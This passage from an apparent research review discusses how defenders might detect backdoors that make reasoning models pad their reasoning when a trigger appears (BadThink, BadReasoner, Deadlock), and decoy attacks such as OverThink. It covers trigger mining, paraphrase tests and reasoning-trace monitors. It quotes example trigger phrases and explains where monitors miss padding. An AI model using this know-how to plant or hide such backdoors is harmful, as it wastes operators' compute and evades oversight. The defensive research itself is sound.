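The closest tested precedent is *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which looks for triggers in the training data of text classifiers. The researchers poisoned 20% of the examples in four datasets, then scored each word by how far its association with a label departed from the normal rate:

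z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those examples that have the label, and p₀ is the share of the whole dataset that has it. The method flags words with extreme scores and discards every example in which a flagged word appears with its associated label. The table shows the share of poisoned examples that the method missed, followed by the share of clean examples it discarded.

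| Dataset | Rare words as trigger | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 24.6% | 1.2% / 26.5% |
| OLID (offensive language) | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 3.9% | 1.2% / 1.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.0% / 3.6% | 0.0% / 5.5% | 25.9% / 12.1% |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.5% / 2.9% |

Word statistics are very good at finding inserted words and sentences when the trigger is common in the data. Request logs are harder to search because reasoning length varies from run to run, whereas the attacker chooses the label of every poisoned example. Triggered requests may also be one in 10,000 instead of one in five. When the poisoning rate was lowered to 1% with the sentence-structure trigger, the method missed 17.1% of the poisoned examples on SST-2 and 0.4% on QNLI.

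Rare phrases would need a measure other than the z-score. If "long" means the longest 1% of requests, any phrase that appears only once, in a long request, gets a z-score of about 10, even though a single appearance has a 1% probability of falling in a long request by chance. Calculating the exact probability avoids this problem.

In *BFClass*, Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) come closer to the full procedure. They used a language model to pick out the word that least fitted its context in each training example, then kept the words strongly associated with one label. This found all the planted single-word triggers and no other words. To sort the remaining examples, they removed the trigger and checked whether the poisoned model changed its answer. They had considered inserting every word in the vocabulary instead, but decided this would take too much computation and be prone to false alarms.

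One study found that medium-frequency words make the best triggers for an attacker. Rare words stand out statistically, and very common ones require more poisoned examples. A trigger's position can also reveal it. When the researchers always inserted "director" in the same place, it appeared there about 20 times as often as in other positions. This clue would be weaker in a request log, because legitimate templates also put phrases in fixed places.

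These methods would apply most directly to a developer's own fine-tuning data, with the length of the reasoning trace as the label. BadThink's main experiments used 500 training examples, 150 of them poisoned, so the trigger phrase would appear 150 times, each time with a very long trace. In Li and colleagues' legal dataset, 2% of the requests for short summaries is about 23 examples. Both numbers are far higher than the statistics require. Mining the training data would also reveal a trigger that nobody has used yet and that is therefore absent from the request logs.

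### Rare and scattered triggers

If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, a log of 40,000 requests contains four triggered requests on average, but often fewer. The defender needs about 78,000 requests for a 95% chance of at least four triggered ones, and about 170,000 for the same chance of at least eleven. An attacker who rotates between several triggers multiplies the number of requests the defender needs.

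A trigger defined by style or meaning has the same effect. Besides their default phrase, Liu and colleagues list "Kindly elucidate each step meticulously" and "Verify the irrefutable soundness of your logical steps", which share almost no wording. If one backdoor responded to all such phrases, each might appear only once or twice in the logs. The same goes for a backdoor that responds to "briefly" and its synonyms.

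Grouping phrases by meaning could combine evidence that is spread across synonyms. Suppose six words for "briefly" each appear twice, always in requests whose reasoning is among the longest 20%. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.04 for any one word, which is unremarkable, but about 4 in a billion for all twelve appearances together.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, show how such a search might work. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a language model's internal state into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They used one to label 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu-3, an open model, and looked for links between prompts and responses. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompt were linked to "hope" in the response, which came from the phrase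 "I hope it is correct".

They then wrote new prompts that varied these features. Tulu-3 had learned to add the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, to some extent even in coding questions. A comparison model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, never added it. A defender would also need to find an association, test it on new prompts and compare the results with a clean model, although the behaviour here was a stock phrase and apparently an accident of how the training data was made. A separate model reads only the text, so the method doesn't need the suspect model's weights.

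Grouping requests by meaning can also hide a trigger. "Kindly elucidate each step meticulously" means much the same as "Please explain every step carefully before answering", so it would end up in a group with thousands of legitimate requests. The defender would also need a feature for the stilted tone. Jiang and colleagues could separate texts by writing style, but neither they nor He and colleagues tested for writing-style triggers.

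### Privacy and retention

Mining requires the text of prompts, which may contain personal or confidential information. How long the operator keeps this text also limits what mining can find. A service that receives 1,000 requests a day and keeps prompts for 30 days holds 30,000 prompts. A trigger that occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts would appear in about three of them, below the minimum of four.

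An operator could delete the prompts sooner and keep only phrase counts, grouped by task and length. Storing hashes (scrambled codes) instead of the phrases adds some protection, but anyone who can compute the hashes can check for a phrase they already suspect. Keeping only phrases that several customers have used would protect privacy better, but it would discard a trigger that a single attacker sends. With counts alone, the operator can still run the insertion test but not the removal test, which needs the original prompts.

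## Comparing a request with its paraphrase

Unlike trigger mining, which needs several requests that share a phrase, a paraphrase comparison can test a single suspicious request, even if the defender doesn't know which of its words matter. The defender rewords the request, runs both versions and compares the lengths of the outputs. If the rewording removes the trigger but keeps the question, a backdoored model should write far less for the new version, while a clean model should write about the same amount for both.

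Liu and colleagues only suggested this comparison, and nobody has published a test of it on an inflation backdoor.

### The procedure

1. Have a trusted model reword the request.
2. Check that the meaning and the difficulty are unchanged.
3. Run each version several times on the suspect model, with identical settings.
4. Compare the average log lengths.
5. Do the same on a clean reference model and subtract its difference.

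The paraphraser shouldn't be the suspect model, which might copy its own trigger into the new version. The paraphraser should replace odd wording with plain wording. It shouldn't answer the question or add hints, because a hint would by itself shorten the reasoning.

Small changes in wording can change a question's meaning. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026), a study of what reasoning models really cost, reproduces a competition problem about a lottery that awards a prize for matching at least two numbers. The correct answer is 116. If a paraphraser wrote "more than two", the answer would be 26, though the reasoning might be just as long. Running both versions on the clean model helps catch such mistakes. Its answers should agree if the paraphrase kept the meaning, and its reasoning should be similar in length if the paraphrase kept the difficulty.

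The calculation for each model is

D = average of ln T(original) − average of ln T(paraphrase)

T is the number of reasoning tokens in one run, and ln is the natural logarithm. The defender then computes

excess = D(suspect) − D(reference)

This is the same double comparison as in the insertion test for mined phrases, but it uses natural logarithms instead of doublings. A spread in natural logarithms is close to the percentage spread that most studies of length report. Averaging logarithms also stops one very long run from dominating the result.

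Comparing the suspect with the reference model separates the effect of a backdoor from the ordinary effects of wording. If the paraphrase drops a sincere request to check every step, or a decoy task, both models should write less, and the excess should stay near zero. A large D suggests a backdoor if it appears only on the suspect, and a decoy or an ordinary instruction if it appears on both models.

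BadReasoner's published averages can illustrate the calculation, although Yi and colleagues added and removed a keyword instead of paraphrasing. On grade-school problems, the tampered 7-billion-parameter model averaged 315 tokens with one keyword and 135 without, so D is ln(315 ÷ 135), or 0.85. The clean control averaged 129 and 150, so its D is −0.15. The excess is 1.0, equivalent to 2.7 times the length. The calculation compares each model with itself, so it doesn't matter that both models are unusually terse.

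### How many runs the comparison needs

Suppose that the natural log of the length varies between runs of the same prompt with a standard deviation of 0.4. This figure is an assumption. It means that about two thirds of runs are between 0.67 and 1.5 times the typical length. With n runs of each version, the standard error of D is

0.4 × √(2/n)

For a single pair, the standard error is 0.57. A tenfold difference in length has a natural logarithm of 2.3, about 4 standard errors from zero, so one pair looks convincing. BadReasoner's increase from 135 to 315 tokens is 2.3-fold, or 1.2 doublings on the length monitor's scale. That is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and a clean model would produce a difference that large about once in 15 comparisons. Running each version four times halves the standard error, so the same difference is 3 standard errors from zero and should occur by chance about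 once in 740 comparisons.

Two papers report how much response length varies between runs of the same prompt, which helps in judging whether 0.4 is realistic. In *CASTILLO*, Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025) ran each prompt ten times on 13 open instruction-tuned models. The standard deviation averaged between 7% and 45% of the mean, depending on the model and the dataset. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports 45% for a small distilled DeepSeek reasoning model and 110% for a small Qwen base model, from 16 responses per prompt on mathematics problems early in training. The table converts these percentages to standard deviations of log length, assuming that log length is normally distributed, and shows how many standard errors each difference would be from zero.

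| Spread in log length | Source | Tenfold, one run each | 2.3-fold, one run each | 2.3-fold, four runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Lowest average in CASTILLO | 23 | 8.6 | 17 |
| 0.40 | Assumed above | 4.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.43 | Highest average in CASTILLO; distilled DeepSeek model | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.89 | Qwen base model | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The assumption is therefore reasonable for the distilled DeepSeek model, which is the closest of these to the models in the backdoor studies. If the suspect model varied as much as the Qwen base model, the defender would need about 20 runs of each version for a 2.3-fold difference to equal 3 standard errors.

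These are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can vary much more. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) collected 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts and found heavy-tailed lengths, with more very long responses than a normal distribution would predict. Wang and colleagues found that a run's length typically differed from its prompt's median by only 12–18%, but some prompts had a run several times as long as the median. Chen and colleagues found that frontier reasoning models' thinking tokens for the same query varied by a factor of up to 9.7 between runs, so a single pair of runs from the two ends of that range would look almost exactly like a tenfold backdoor effect.

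A defender can guard against this with a test that uses only the order of the lengths. If the two versions are equivalent, the chance that all four runs of the original are longer than all four runs of the paraphrase is 1 in 70. With eight runs of each, it is 1 in 12,870. The test assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it needs more runs to reach the same confidence as a test that does.

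The spread also depends on the model. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled version may solve a problem with a short trace in one run and produce a long one in the next. QwQ and Qwen3 have a more stable default length. Repeated runs of ordinary prompts on the suspect model therefore give the best estimate of the spread.

Two other factors raise the number of runs needed. An effect that averages 3 standard errors will clear a threshold of 3 only half the time. With a spread of 0.4, the defender needs ten runs of each version to catch about 95% of 2.3-fold increases at that threshold. The reference model also adds noise. If it varies as much as the suspect, the standard error of the excess is 0.4 × √(4/n), and a 2.3-fold difference needs eight runs of each version on each model, 32 in total, to average 3 standard errors.

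If several suspicious requests come from the same account, the defender can combine them. Moon used a suitable design to compare two API settings, making five calls per setting on each of 30 problems and averaging the calls within each problem before comparing the settings. The problems then count as the independent observations, and the extra calls only make each one more precise. Treating the 150 calls per setting as 150 separate problems would make the result look more certain than it is. The request and its paraphrase must also run at the same reasoning effort, since *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that output tokens rise steadily with the effort setting.

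### Triggers that survive rewording

Paraphrasing is likely to remove a trigger that is a rare phrase or a repeated keyword. A paraphrase of an arithmetic question would probably drop "TODO TODO" from the end, or five exclamation marks from the start. It would also probably spell a disguised "Hi" in ordinary Latin letters.

BadThink's triggers seem well suited to this comparison because Liu and colleagues list each one beside a common instruction with the same meaning. For example, they pair "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations" with "Double-check your reasoning thoroughly", which is roughly what a good paraphraser would write. A clean model should respond similarly to both. Liu and colleagues assume that no sanitiser removes the triggers before they reach the model, but concede that aggressive sanitising can suppress them. They don't report whether the common instructions also activate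 the backdoor.

That is uncertain because Liu and colleagues describe the triggers as shifts in style, and a tampered model may have learned to react to something broader than one sentence. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) describes attacks in which text classifiers learn to react to a style that differs enough from the rest of their training data, rather than to a particular phrase. A paraphraser that writes plain modern English should remove an archaic or bureaucratic style, but one that preserves the author's tone may keep it.

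A paraphraser can also introduce a trigger. The attack in that study uses a language model to rewrite text in the trigger style. If an attacker chose a style close to the paraphraser's usual one, the paraphrase would activate the backdoor and the original might not. The defender should therefore investigate a large difference in either direction.

Backdoors that synonyms also activate are the hardest to detect this way. A paraphrase may replace "briefly" with "in short" or "succinctly", and Li and colleagues found that many such words also activated their backdoor. Both responses would then be too long, and their lengths would be similar. Replacing the adverb with a number, such as by asking for a 30-word summary, might help because it still requests brevity but is further from the trained wording. Nobody has tested whether this would avoid the backdoor.

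For these reasons, finding no difference is only weak evidence that a model is clean. Suppose rewording removes the trigger in 80% of cases and the test detects 95% of the resulting drops. The test would still miss 24% of triggered requests, so finding no difference would cut the odds of a backdoor to about a quarter of what they were. If rewording removed the trigger in only 20% of cases, the test would miss 81%, and the odds would fall by only about a fifth.

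Using several different paraphrases improves the chances of detecting a backdoor, especially if one restates the task from scratch instead of replacing individual words. This helps less when the trigger covers a range of related meanings, because every paraphrase has to keep the meaning of the request. An attacker could train such a backdoor by varying the wording of the poisoned examples, but honest users would then set it off more often.

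### Evidence from decoy tasks and text backdoors

The closest test on reasoning models is in *OverThink*, which concerns decoy tasks in documents that a model retrieves. The researchers had a model paraphrase the retrieved text before the reasoning model read it. The table shows their results on MuSR, a set of puzzles that require multi-step reasoning about a long story.

| Retrieved text | Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
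|---|---|---|
| Clean | 540 | 60% |
| General decoy, no defence | 3,710 | 100% |
| General decoy, paraphrased | 250 | 50% |
| Decoy written to fit the story, paraphrased | 820 | 40% |

Paraphrasing removed the effect of the general decoy, a template that fits any document. With the decoy written for a particular story, reasoning was still about 1.5 times as long as with clean text. The attacker ties this second kind of decoy to facts that the model needs for its answer, so a faithful paraphrase is likely to keep it.

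After paraphrasing, the model's reasoning on text with the general decoy is less than half as long as its reasoning on clean text. Removing a decoy should only return the length to normal, so the paraphraser may also have deleted useful information or made the puzzles easier. The comparison doesn't include a paraphrased clean document, which could have shown how much of the drop was unrelated to the decoy. A paraphrase comparison for backdoors would have the same problem without a paraphrased clean request.

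The accuracy figures are too erratic to show how much damage paraphrasing does. They are all multiples of ten, which suggests a sample of about ten puzzles, and it is hard to see why a decoy would raise accuracy from 60% to 100%.

A decoy is also easier to break by paraphrasing than a trigger, because it must remain a solvable problem with its numbers and rules intact, while a trigger only has to remain recognisable to a model trained to respond to it. Success against general decoys is therefore weak evidence that paraphrasing would work against a trigger such as "briefly". The test does show that rewording can greatly change reasoning length without changing the user's question.

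Research on text classifiers is closer to the backdoor case. Yan (2023) reasons in *ParaFuzz* that a trigger shouldn't change a text's meaning, because the attacker wants to remain unnoticed. Paraphrasing should therefore leave a clean text's label unchanged but return a poisoned text to its true label. The method searches for paraphrasing instructions that remove triggers but preserve meaning, using fuzzing, a software-testing technique that tries many altered inputs to find faults. On four datasets and four types of backdoor, including style triggers, it had better precision and recall than three established detectors.

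The search for good instructions should also work for reasoning models. A defender could plant a known inflation backdoor in a copy of the model, try different instructions for the paraphraser, and keep those that most reliably return reasoning length to normal. The results transfer less well, because a classifier's label either changes or doesn't, while reasoning length varies from run to run even on the same prompt.

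*Probe before You Talk* (2025) includes paraphrasing, by translating the prompt into German and back, among its baseline defences against backdoors that make a language model comply with harmful requests. According to the study, this approach lacks generality because it relies on assumptions about the clean data and the form of the trigger. On its account, deleting important words from a harmful request can also change the response greatly even if the request contains no trigger. A paraphrase that loses part of the task can likewise distort a length comparison.

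Another detector, STRIP, alters the input heavily and treats an unchanged prediction as a sign of a backdoor, as *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) explains. ParaFuzz interprets stability in the opposite way, but the two approaches are compatible because STRIP relies on the trigger surviving the changes, while ParaFuzz relies on paraphrasing to remove it. A reworded request that still produces an oddly long reasoning trace therefore deserves further tests, particularly if the clean model's trace is short. According to the same survey, methods that alter the input generally detect backdoors more accurately than those that look for unnatural wording, but they require more computation.

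### Cost and exact wording

Running a paraphrase of every request would add far more computation than most attacks do. Suppose a normal trace is 300 tokens and one request in 10,000 triggers a trace of 10,000 tokens. The attack then adds about 0.3% to the total number of reasoning tokens. One extra run per request would add about 100% and provide only one noisy comparison for each.

Testing a random 1% of requests would reduce the overhead to 1%, but in a service with a million requests a day, 100 of them triggered, the sample would contain only about one triggered request a day. Using the comparison after length monitoring raises an alarm makes more sense. The defender needs fresh runs of the original request, not just its logged length, as in the removal test for mined phrases.

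For the same 10,000-token request, running each version eight times on both models would use about 87,000 tokens, or 87 cents at $10 per million. Stopping each run at 3,000 tokens would cut the cost to about 31 cents and still show a tenfold difference. If the models are agents, the defender also has to disable their tools or use a copy of the environment, so that the 32 runs don't each send the same email.

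Some requests are hard to reword without changing the problem. Changing a variable name or error message in code can do this, as can changing a quantifier such as "at least" in mathematics. The defender can leave code blocks, formulas and quotations unchanged and reword only the text around them, but a trigger inside the unchanged part would survive. For example, BadReasoner's keyword, "TODO", is a standard comment marker in programming, so it could appear in a code file without looking out of place.

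### Rewording every input as prevention

An operator can also paraphrase every input and send the model only the paraphrase. This avoids the repeated runs and may stop some triggers from reaching the model. However, it adds delay, and it can be expensive for agents that read long documents, because the paraphraser has to write out text that the model would otherwise only read. It also risks losing exact wording in every request, not just in the few that raise an alarm.

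This kind of prevention doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor. Any backdoor stays in place, and the operator sees normal output lengths until a trigger survives the rewording. The operator could keep some ability to detect a backdoor by sending a small random share of requests unchanged and comparing the average output lengths of the two groups, but a rare trigger would barely change the averages.

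Random assignment works much better for prompt templates. If a plug-in adds a trigger to every request, the operator can rewrite the template once and use the new version for a random half of the traffic. Output length varies more between different questions than between repeated runs of the same question, but the groups can be large. With an assumed spread of 1.1 in log length between requests and 200 requests in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.11, so even a 2.3-fold difference in length would be almost 8 standard errors from zero. The test requires no extra generations, and the operator can keep the rewritten template if it works.

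## Checking the reasoning text for odd style or lack of progress

A defender who can read the full reasoning trace can look for padding that differs in style from the model's normal reasoning, repeats itself, or contributes nothing to the answer. Unlike the paraphrase comparison, most of these checks need only one run. Some also work while the model is still writing, so the defender can stop it before it uses a lot of computation.

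Researchers have tried only two of these checks on backdoors that lengthen reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested whether BadThink can be detected from the style of the reasoning text, and another group used a second language model to find the loops that Deadlock produces. The other evidence comes from decoy tasks, ordinary overthinking and backdoors that don't inflate computation.

### BadThink's test of style

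Liu and colleagues reduced each trace to six numbers:

- word variety, measured by the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words)
- average word length
- the share of stopwords, which are common words such as "the" and "of"
- average sentence length
- the standard deviation of sentence length
- the share of punctuation

Liu and colleagues then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's clean traces from its triggered ones. They first tried it on a crude version of the attack, which repeats the original reasoning several times, separated by phrases such as "Let's re-evaluate". The classifier's accuracy on new traces was 88.89% for this version and 66.67% for BadThink's optimised padding, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that optimisation makes the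 padding much harder to spot.

The paper doesn't give the number of test traces, but it was probably very small. The two accuracies are exactly 8/9 and 6/9, and the experiments used 15 inputs per model and dataset. With 15 clean and 15 triggered traces, the common choice of holding out 30% for testing would give nine test traces, or 18 if both datasets were used.

With 18 test traces, the 95% confidence intervals are about 67–97% for the crude version and 44–84% for the optimised one. The intervals overlap, and the one for the optimised version includes 50%. Random guessing would get at least 12 of 18 right about 12% of the time. With nine traces, the intervals widen to 57–98% and 35–88%. If the test set was this small, the experiment can't show that optimised padding is harder to spot than crude repetition, or that this classifier can spot optimised padding at all.

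### Word variety and length

An accuracy of 67% is also surprisingly low, because the type-token ratio depends heavily on length and BadThink's triggered traces are many times longer than clean ones. The longer a text gets, the more of its words have already appeared. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) derives the relationship from Heaps' law, an empirical rule about how vocabulary grows:

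type-token ratio ≈ α × L^(β − 1)

L is the length of the text, and α and β are constants that depend on the kind of text. Since β is less than 1, the ratio falls as L rises. The formula is accurate only for long texts, but it shows the size of the effect. If β were 0.6, a text 33 times as long would have about a quarter of the ratio, even if the same author wrote both in the same style.

This one feature should therefore have separated most triggered traces from clean ones. Perhaps the classifier had too few examples to learn from, since a test set of nine or 18 would leave only 21 or 42 for training. Liu and colleagues may also have shortened the traces first, though they don't mention it. The effect is even stronger for the crude attack than the formula implies, because repeating a passage adds almost no new words. Nine copies of a passage have about a ninth of the original ratio.

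With the plain ratio, every long trace would look odd, including clean traces on hard problems, so the check would add little to a length monitor. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026) describes a remedy from the study of political speeches, the moving-average type-token ratio, which averages the ratio over a sliding window of fixed size. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated patients with depression, uses MTLD, the average number of words it takes for the ratio to fall to 0.72, calculated forwards and backwards through the text. MTLD is unstable for very short texts, so the benchmark leaves out conversations with fewer than 100 patient tokens, but most reasoning traces are longer than that.

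### Measuring drift from a clean baseline

Liu and colleagues trained their classifier on labelled examples of clean and triggered traces. A defender has no triggered traces to label until they find the trigger, and by then they have little need for the classifier. Training it on a different backdoor may not help, because the padding can look different. For example, BadReasoner adds short checks of the answer, while BadThink adds long general remarks.

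The drift check that Liu and colleagues suggest would need only clean traces. A simple procedure would start with clean traces on the same kind of task. The defender calculates the mean and standard deviation of each feature, using a length-resistant measure of word variety. A new trace then gets the score

drift = (z₁² + z₂² + … + z₆²) ÷ 6

where each z is the number of standard deviations between the trace and the clean mean for one feature. Clean traces average about 1. Suppose a trace has sentences 3 standard deviations longer than normal and word variety 2 standard deviations lower, and the other four features are off by 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The score is (9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 6, or about 2.6. The defender would raise an alarm if this exceeded, say, the 99th percentile for clean traces.

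The clean traces should ideally come from an untampered copy of the model. A defender without one could collect traces from the suspect model on plainly worded questions they wrote themselves, since these are unlikely to contain a rare trigger.

BadThink's traces may show drift because GPT-4o wrote the padding, while the clean training examples come from a DeepSeek reasoning model. GPT-4o also graded the candidate passages, weighting their match to the clean traces at 60% and their fluency at 40%. Neither grade uses the six features directly. An attacker who expected a drift check could add the features to the grading and keep the passage with the lowest drift score.

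The change in style may be easier to see within a single trace, because BadThink puts its padding before the real reasoning. A defender could divide the trace into windows and look for an abrupt change where the padding ends. Differences between questions would not affect this comparison, but clean traces may also change style when the model moves from planning to calculation.

Counting particular words may also help. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), which describes a prompt-based attack on reasoning models, recommends watching logs for unusually frequent markers of uncertainty such as "but" and "maybe". Such signals can carry information beyond length. Lee and colleagues found that among clean traces of similar length, those with wrong answers contained more unproductive self-reflection. This supports the method only indirectly, because an inflation backdoor is meant to keep the answers right.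 Counting "wait" would expose Deadlock, and counting "let's double-check" might help detect BadReasoner.

Repetition alone doesn't prove tampering. According to *Circular Reasoning* (2026), most reasoning models, both open and closed, severely repeat numbers or statements. Repeated statements are much more common in reasoning models than in base or instruction-tuned ones. A defender therefore needs to know how often the clean model repeats itself on similar questions.

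### Measuring progress towards an answer

Aziz and Kibria built their monitor, RecurGuard, to catch decoy tasks. It measures whether each new part of a trace is closer to the user's question or to what the model has already written. It divides the trace into chunks of 64 words, and a small language model converts each chunk and the question into lists of 384 numbers. The cosine between two lists measures how similar the texts are in meaning. For each chunk, RecurGuard calculates three quantities:

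- **Recurrence** is the share of the previous 20 chunks whose similarity to the new one is above 0.70. Early in a trace, it uses however many chunks there are.
- **Volume growth** is the change in the average distance between chunks when the new one joins the previous 20. A value near or below zero means that the new chunk covers little new ground.
- **Task progress** is the chunk's similarity to the question minus its greatest similarity to any earlier chunk.

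A chunk counts as bad if recurrence is above 0.20, volume growth is below 0.01 and task progress is below −0.738. The first two chunks of a trace never count as bad. Three bad chunks in a row trigger an alarm, and the operator can then stop the model.

In an invented example, the fourth chunk of a trace has a similarity of 0.12 to the question and 0.90, 0.82 and 0.60 to the three earlier chunks.

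- Two of the three earlier chunks are above 0.70, so recurrence is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.
- Task progress is 0.12 − 0.90, or −0.78.
- The distance between two chunks is √(2 − 2 × similarity), which gives 0.45, 0.60 and 0.89 for the new chunk. If the three earlier chunks are 0.80 apart on average, the new average over all six pairs is (3 × 0.80 + 0.45 + 0.60 + 0.89) ÷ 6, or 0.72. Volume growth is 0.72 − 0.80, or −0.08.

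The chunk is bad on all three measures. If the fifth and sixth are as well, RecurGuard raises the alarm after 384 words.

### How well the progress monitor works

The table shows how often RecurGuard and two simpler checks flagged responses from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The compression check flags output that compresses unusually well, a sign of repetition. The answer check flags final output whose average similarity to the question is below 0.318.

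| Requests | Average inflation | RecurGuard | Compression check | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink decoy | 22.8 times | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| ExtendAttack decoy | 22.5 times | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Decoy on the user's topic | 11.9 times | 21% | 3% | 38% |
| Decoy aligned with the user's task | 2.2 times | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Clean question answering (SQuAD) | – | 0% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Clean coding (HumanEval) | – | 1% | 27% | 1% |
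| Clean grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | – | 0% | 2% | 89% |

RecurGuard detected almost all cases of the two published attacks and flagged at most 1% of clean responses on any task, including the code task on which the simple length rules failed. The strongest evidence on false positives is that it flagged none of the responses to 150 SQuAD questions that were not used to set the thresholds, so the true rate is probably below 2.5%. The evidence from the other three clean tasks is weaker because 30 of the 100 examples in each were also used to set the thresholds.

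Task progress alone detected 99% of the OverThink attacks with no false positives. Recurrence or volume growth alone detected all of them but also flagged about 5% of clean responses. Checking the answer's similarity to the question isn't enough. The answer check flagged 89% of harmless summaries because a summary resembles the article more than the instruction to summarise it. RecurGuard passed these summaries because each chunk introduced something new.

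RecurGuard did much worse when Aziz and Kibria wrote decoys to evade it. With a puzzle that borrowed words from the user's topic, the model still wrote 11.9 times as much as normal, and RecurGuard caught only 21% of the attacks. RecurGuard caught none of the attacks that used filler aligned to the user's task, but the model then wrote only 2.2 times as much as normal. Aziz and Kibria explain that text that stays close to the question tends to lead the model to an answer, after which it stops.

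That trade-off probably doesn't hold for backdoors. A decoy has to make an untampered model reason at length through the prompt alone, whereas an attacker who poisons the training data can train a model to write thousands of on-topic tokens before it answers. BadThink already does something similar, with padding that is broadly about mathematics.

RecurGuard also needs the original reasoning text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned only summaries of its reasoning, and RecurGuard detected just 5 of 30 attacks on it (16.7%, 95% interval 7–34%), because summarising removes much of the repetition that the monitor relies on. The answer check detected all 30 attacks, but it would be poorly suited to finding an inflation backdoor, because the final answer looks normal.

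### Padding that the progress monitor may miss

Nobody has tested RecurGuard on a training-time backdoor, but its thresholds allow some predictions.

A similarity can't be greater than 1, so task progress can fall below −0.738 only if the chunk's similarity to the question is below 0.262. Any chunk above that level passes, even if it repeats an earlier chunk word for word. BadReasoner's extra checks reuse the question's numbers and objects, so they would probably pass. The crude version of BadThink, which repeats a genuine solution, might also pass.

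BadThink's optimised padding could pass RecurGuard for the opposite reason. Some of it may be far from the question, such as a discussion of fractal dimension in response to a word problem, but the published excerpt moves from one idea to another. A chunk that doesn't closely resemble an earlier one is unlikely to score below −0.738. RecurGuard might still catch the padding if the full passage repeats the same general remarks often enough.

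Some traces are too short to be flagged, because the earliest possible alarm comes after five chunks, or 320 words. With one trigger keyword, BadReasoner's traces on grade-school problems averaged only 315 tokens, so most would end before that point.

Deadlock should be much easier to detect. Chunks of "Wait but wait but wait" are almost identical to one another and unrelated to the question, so task progress should be close to −1.

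### Using a second model to read the trace

A language model can judge whether a passage is relevant more directly than a similarity score can. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reasoning Safety Monitor, which sends each step of a trace to a second model together with the question and all previous steps. A step ends at a blank line or after 512 tokens. The second model checks the step for six faults: misreading the question, faulty logic, wrong calculation, loops, drifting from the goal and jumping to a conclusion. If it finds one, the monitor stops the trace.

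This is the only monitor of reasoning text that researchers have tried on one of the five inflation designs, Deadlock. Human annotators read 240 Deadlock traces and classed the first fault as a loop in 56% and a misreading in 31%. The researchers then tested the monitor on 600 traces, 100 from each of six sources, including Deadlock and OverThink. It located the first faulty step in 92% of all traces and in 97% of those where the fault was a loop or drift from the goal.

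Every trace in the test contained a fault, so these percentages are not ordinary detection rates. In a separate test, the monitor let about 98% of valid reasoning continue. Deadlock's loops are also easy to recognise. The paper mentions BadThink among earlier attacks but doesn't test the monitor on it.

The monitor might do better than RecurGuard on BadThink's padding, because its definition of drift includes irrelevant tangents. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning for a sum about hair clips digresses into the history of the paper clip. BadReasoner would be harder to detect, because its extra checks are relevant and mostly correct. The monitor is also instructed not to flag hypotheses or self-questioning, which are normal in clean reasoning.

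Rereading the whole trace at each step is expensive. Checking a 10,000-token trace every 512 tokens takes 20 calls, which together process about 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Checking every 100 tokens raises the total to about 500,000. Lower input prices and reuse of stored computation would help, but monitoring every request this way could still cost more than a rare attack. An operator could start the monitor only when a trace passes twice its predicted length.

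### Stopping after the first correct solution

Research on ordinary overthinking offers a way to limit padding without judging its wording. In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a small detector on a model's internal state, treating everything up to the end of the first correct solution as useful reasoning and everything after it as overthinking. The detector scores each token as the model writes. When the score passes 0.5, the system cuts the trace back to the end of a sentence or line and prompts the model for its final answer.

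Across five models and five benchmarks, this made responses 28–77% shorter. Accuracy stayed the same or improved in 22 of the 25 combinations. When the researchers kept the same share of the reasoning but cut at fixed or random points instead, accuracy fell by about 5 to 20 percentage points.

The internal state is also more informative than the words. In a test on tokens just before and just after the first correct solution, a classifier that used the internal state was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for one that used one- and two-word sequences. Checking it could help detect padding written to resemble normal reasoning.

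Nobody has tested ROM on an inflation backdoor. BadReasoner's extra checks probably come after the model has found the answer, so ROM might remove many of them. BadThink's padding comes before the first solution, where the detector learned to treat everything as useful, so ROM could let thousands of tokens through. Poisoning may also change the model's internal state enough to cause errors in a detector trained on the clean model.

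An intervention by ROM is almost no evidence of a backdoor, because ROM intervened in 89.7% of one clean Qwen model's responses to a set of mathematics problems. To detect tampering, a defender could run ROM without letting it stop the model, count the tokens generated after it signals, and compare that count with the clean model's.

### Unusually confident text

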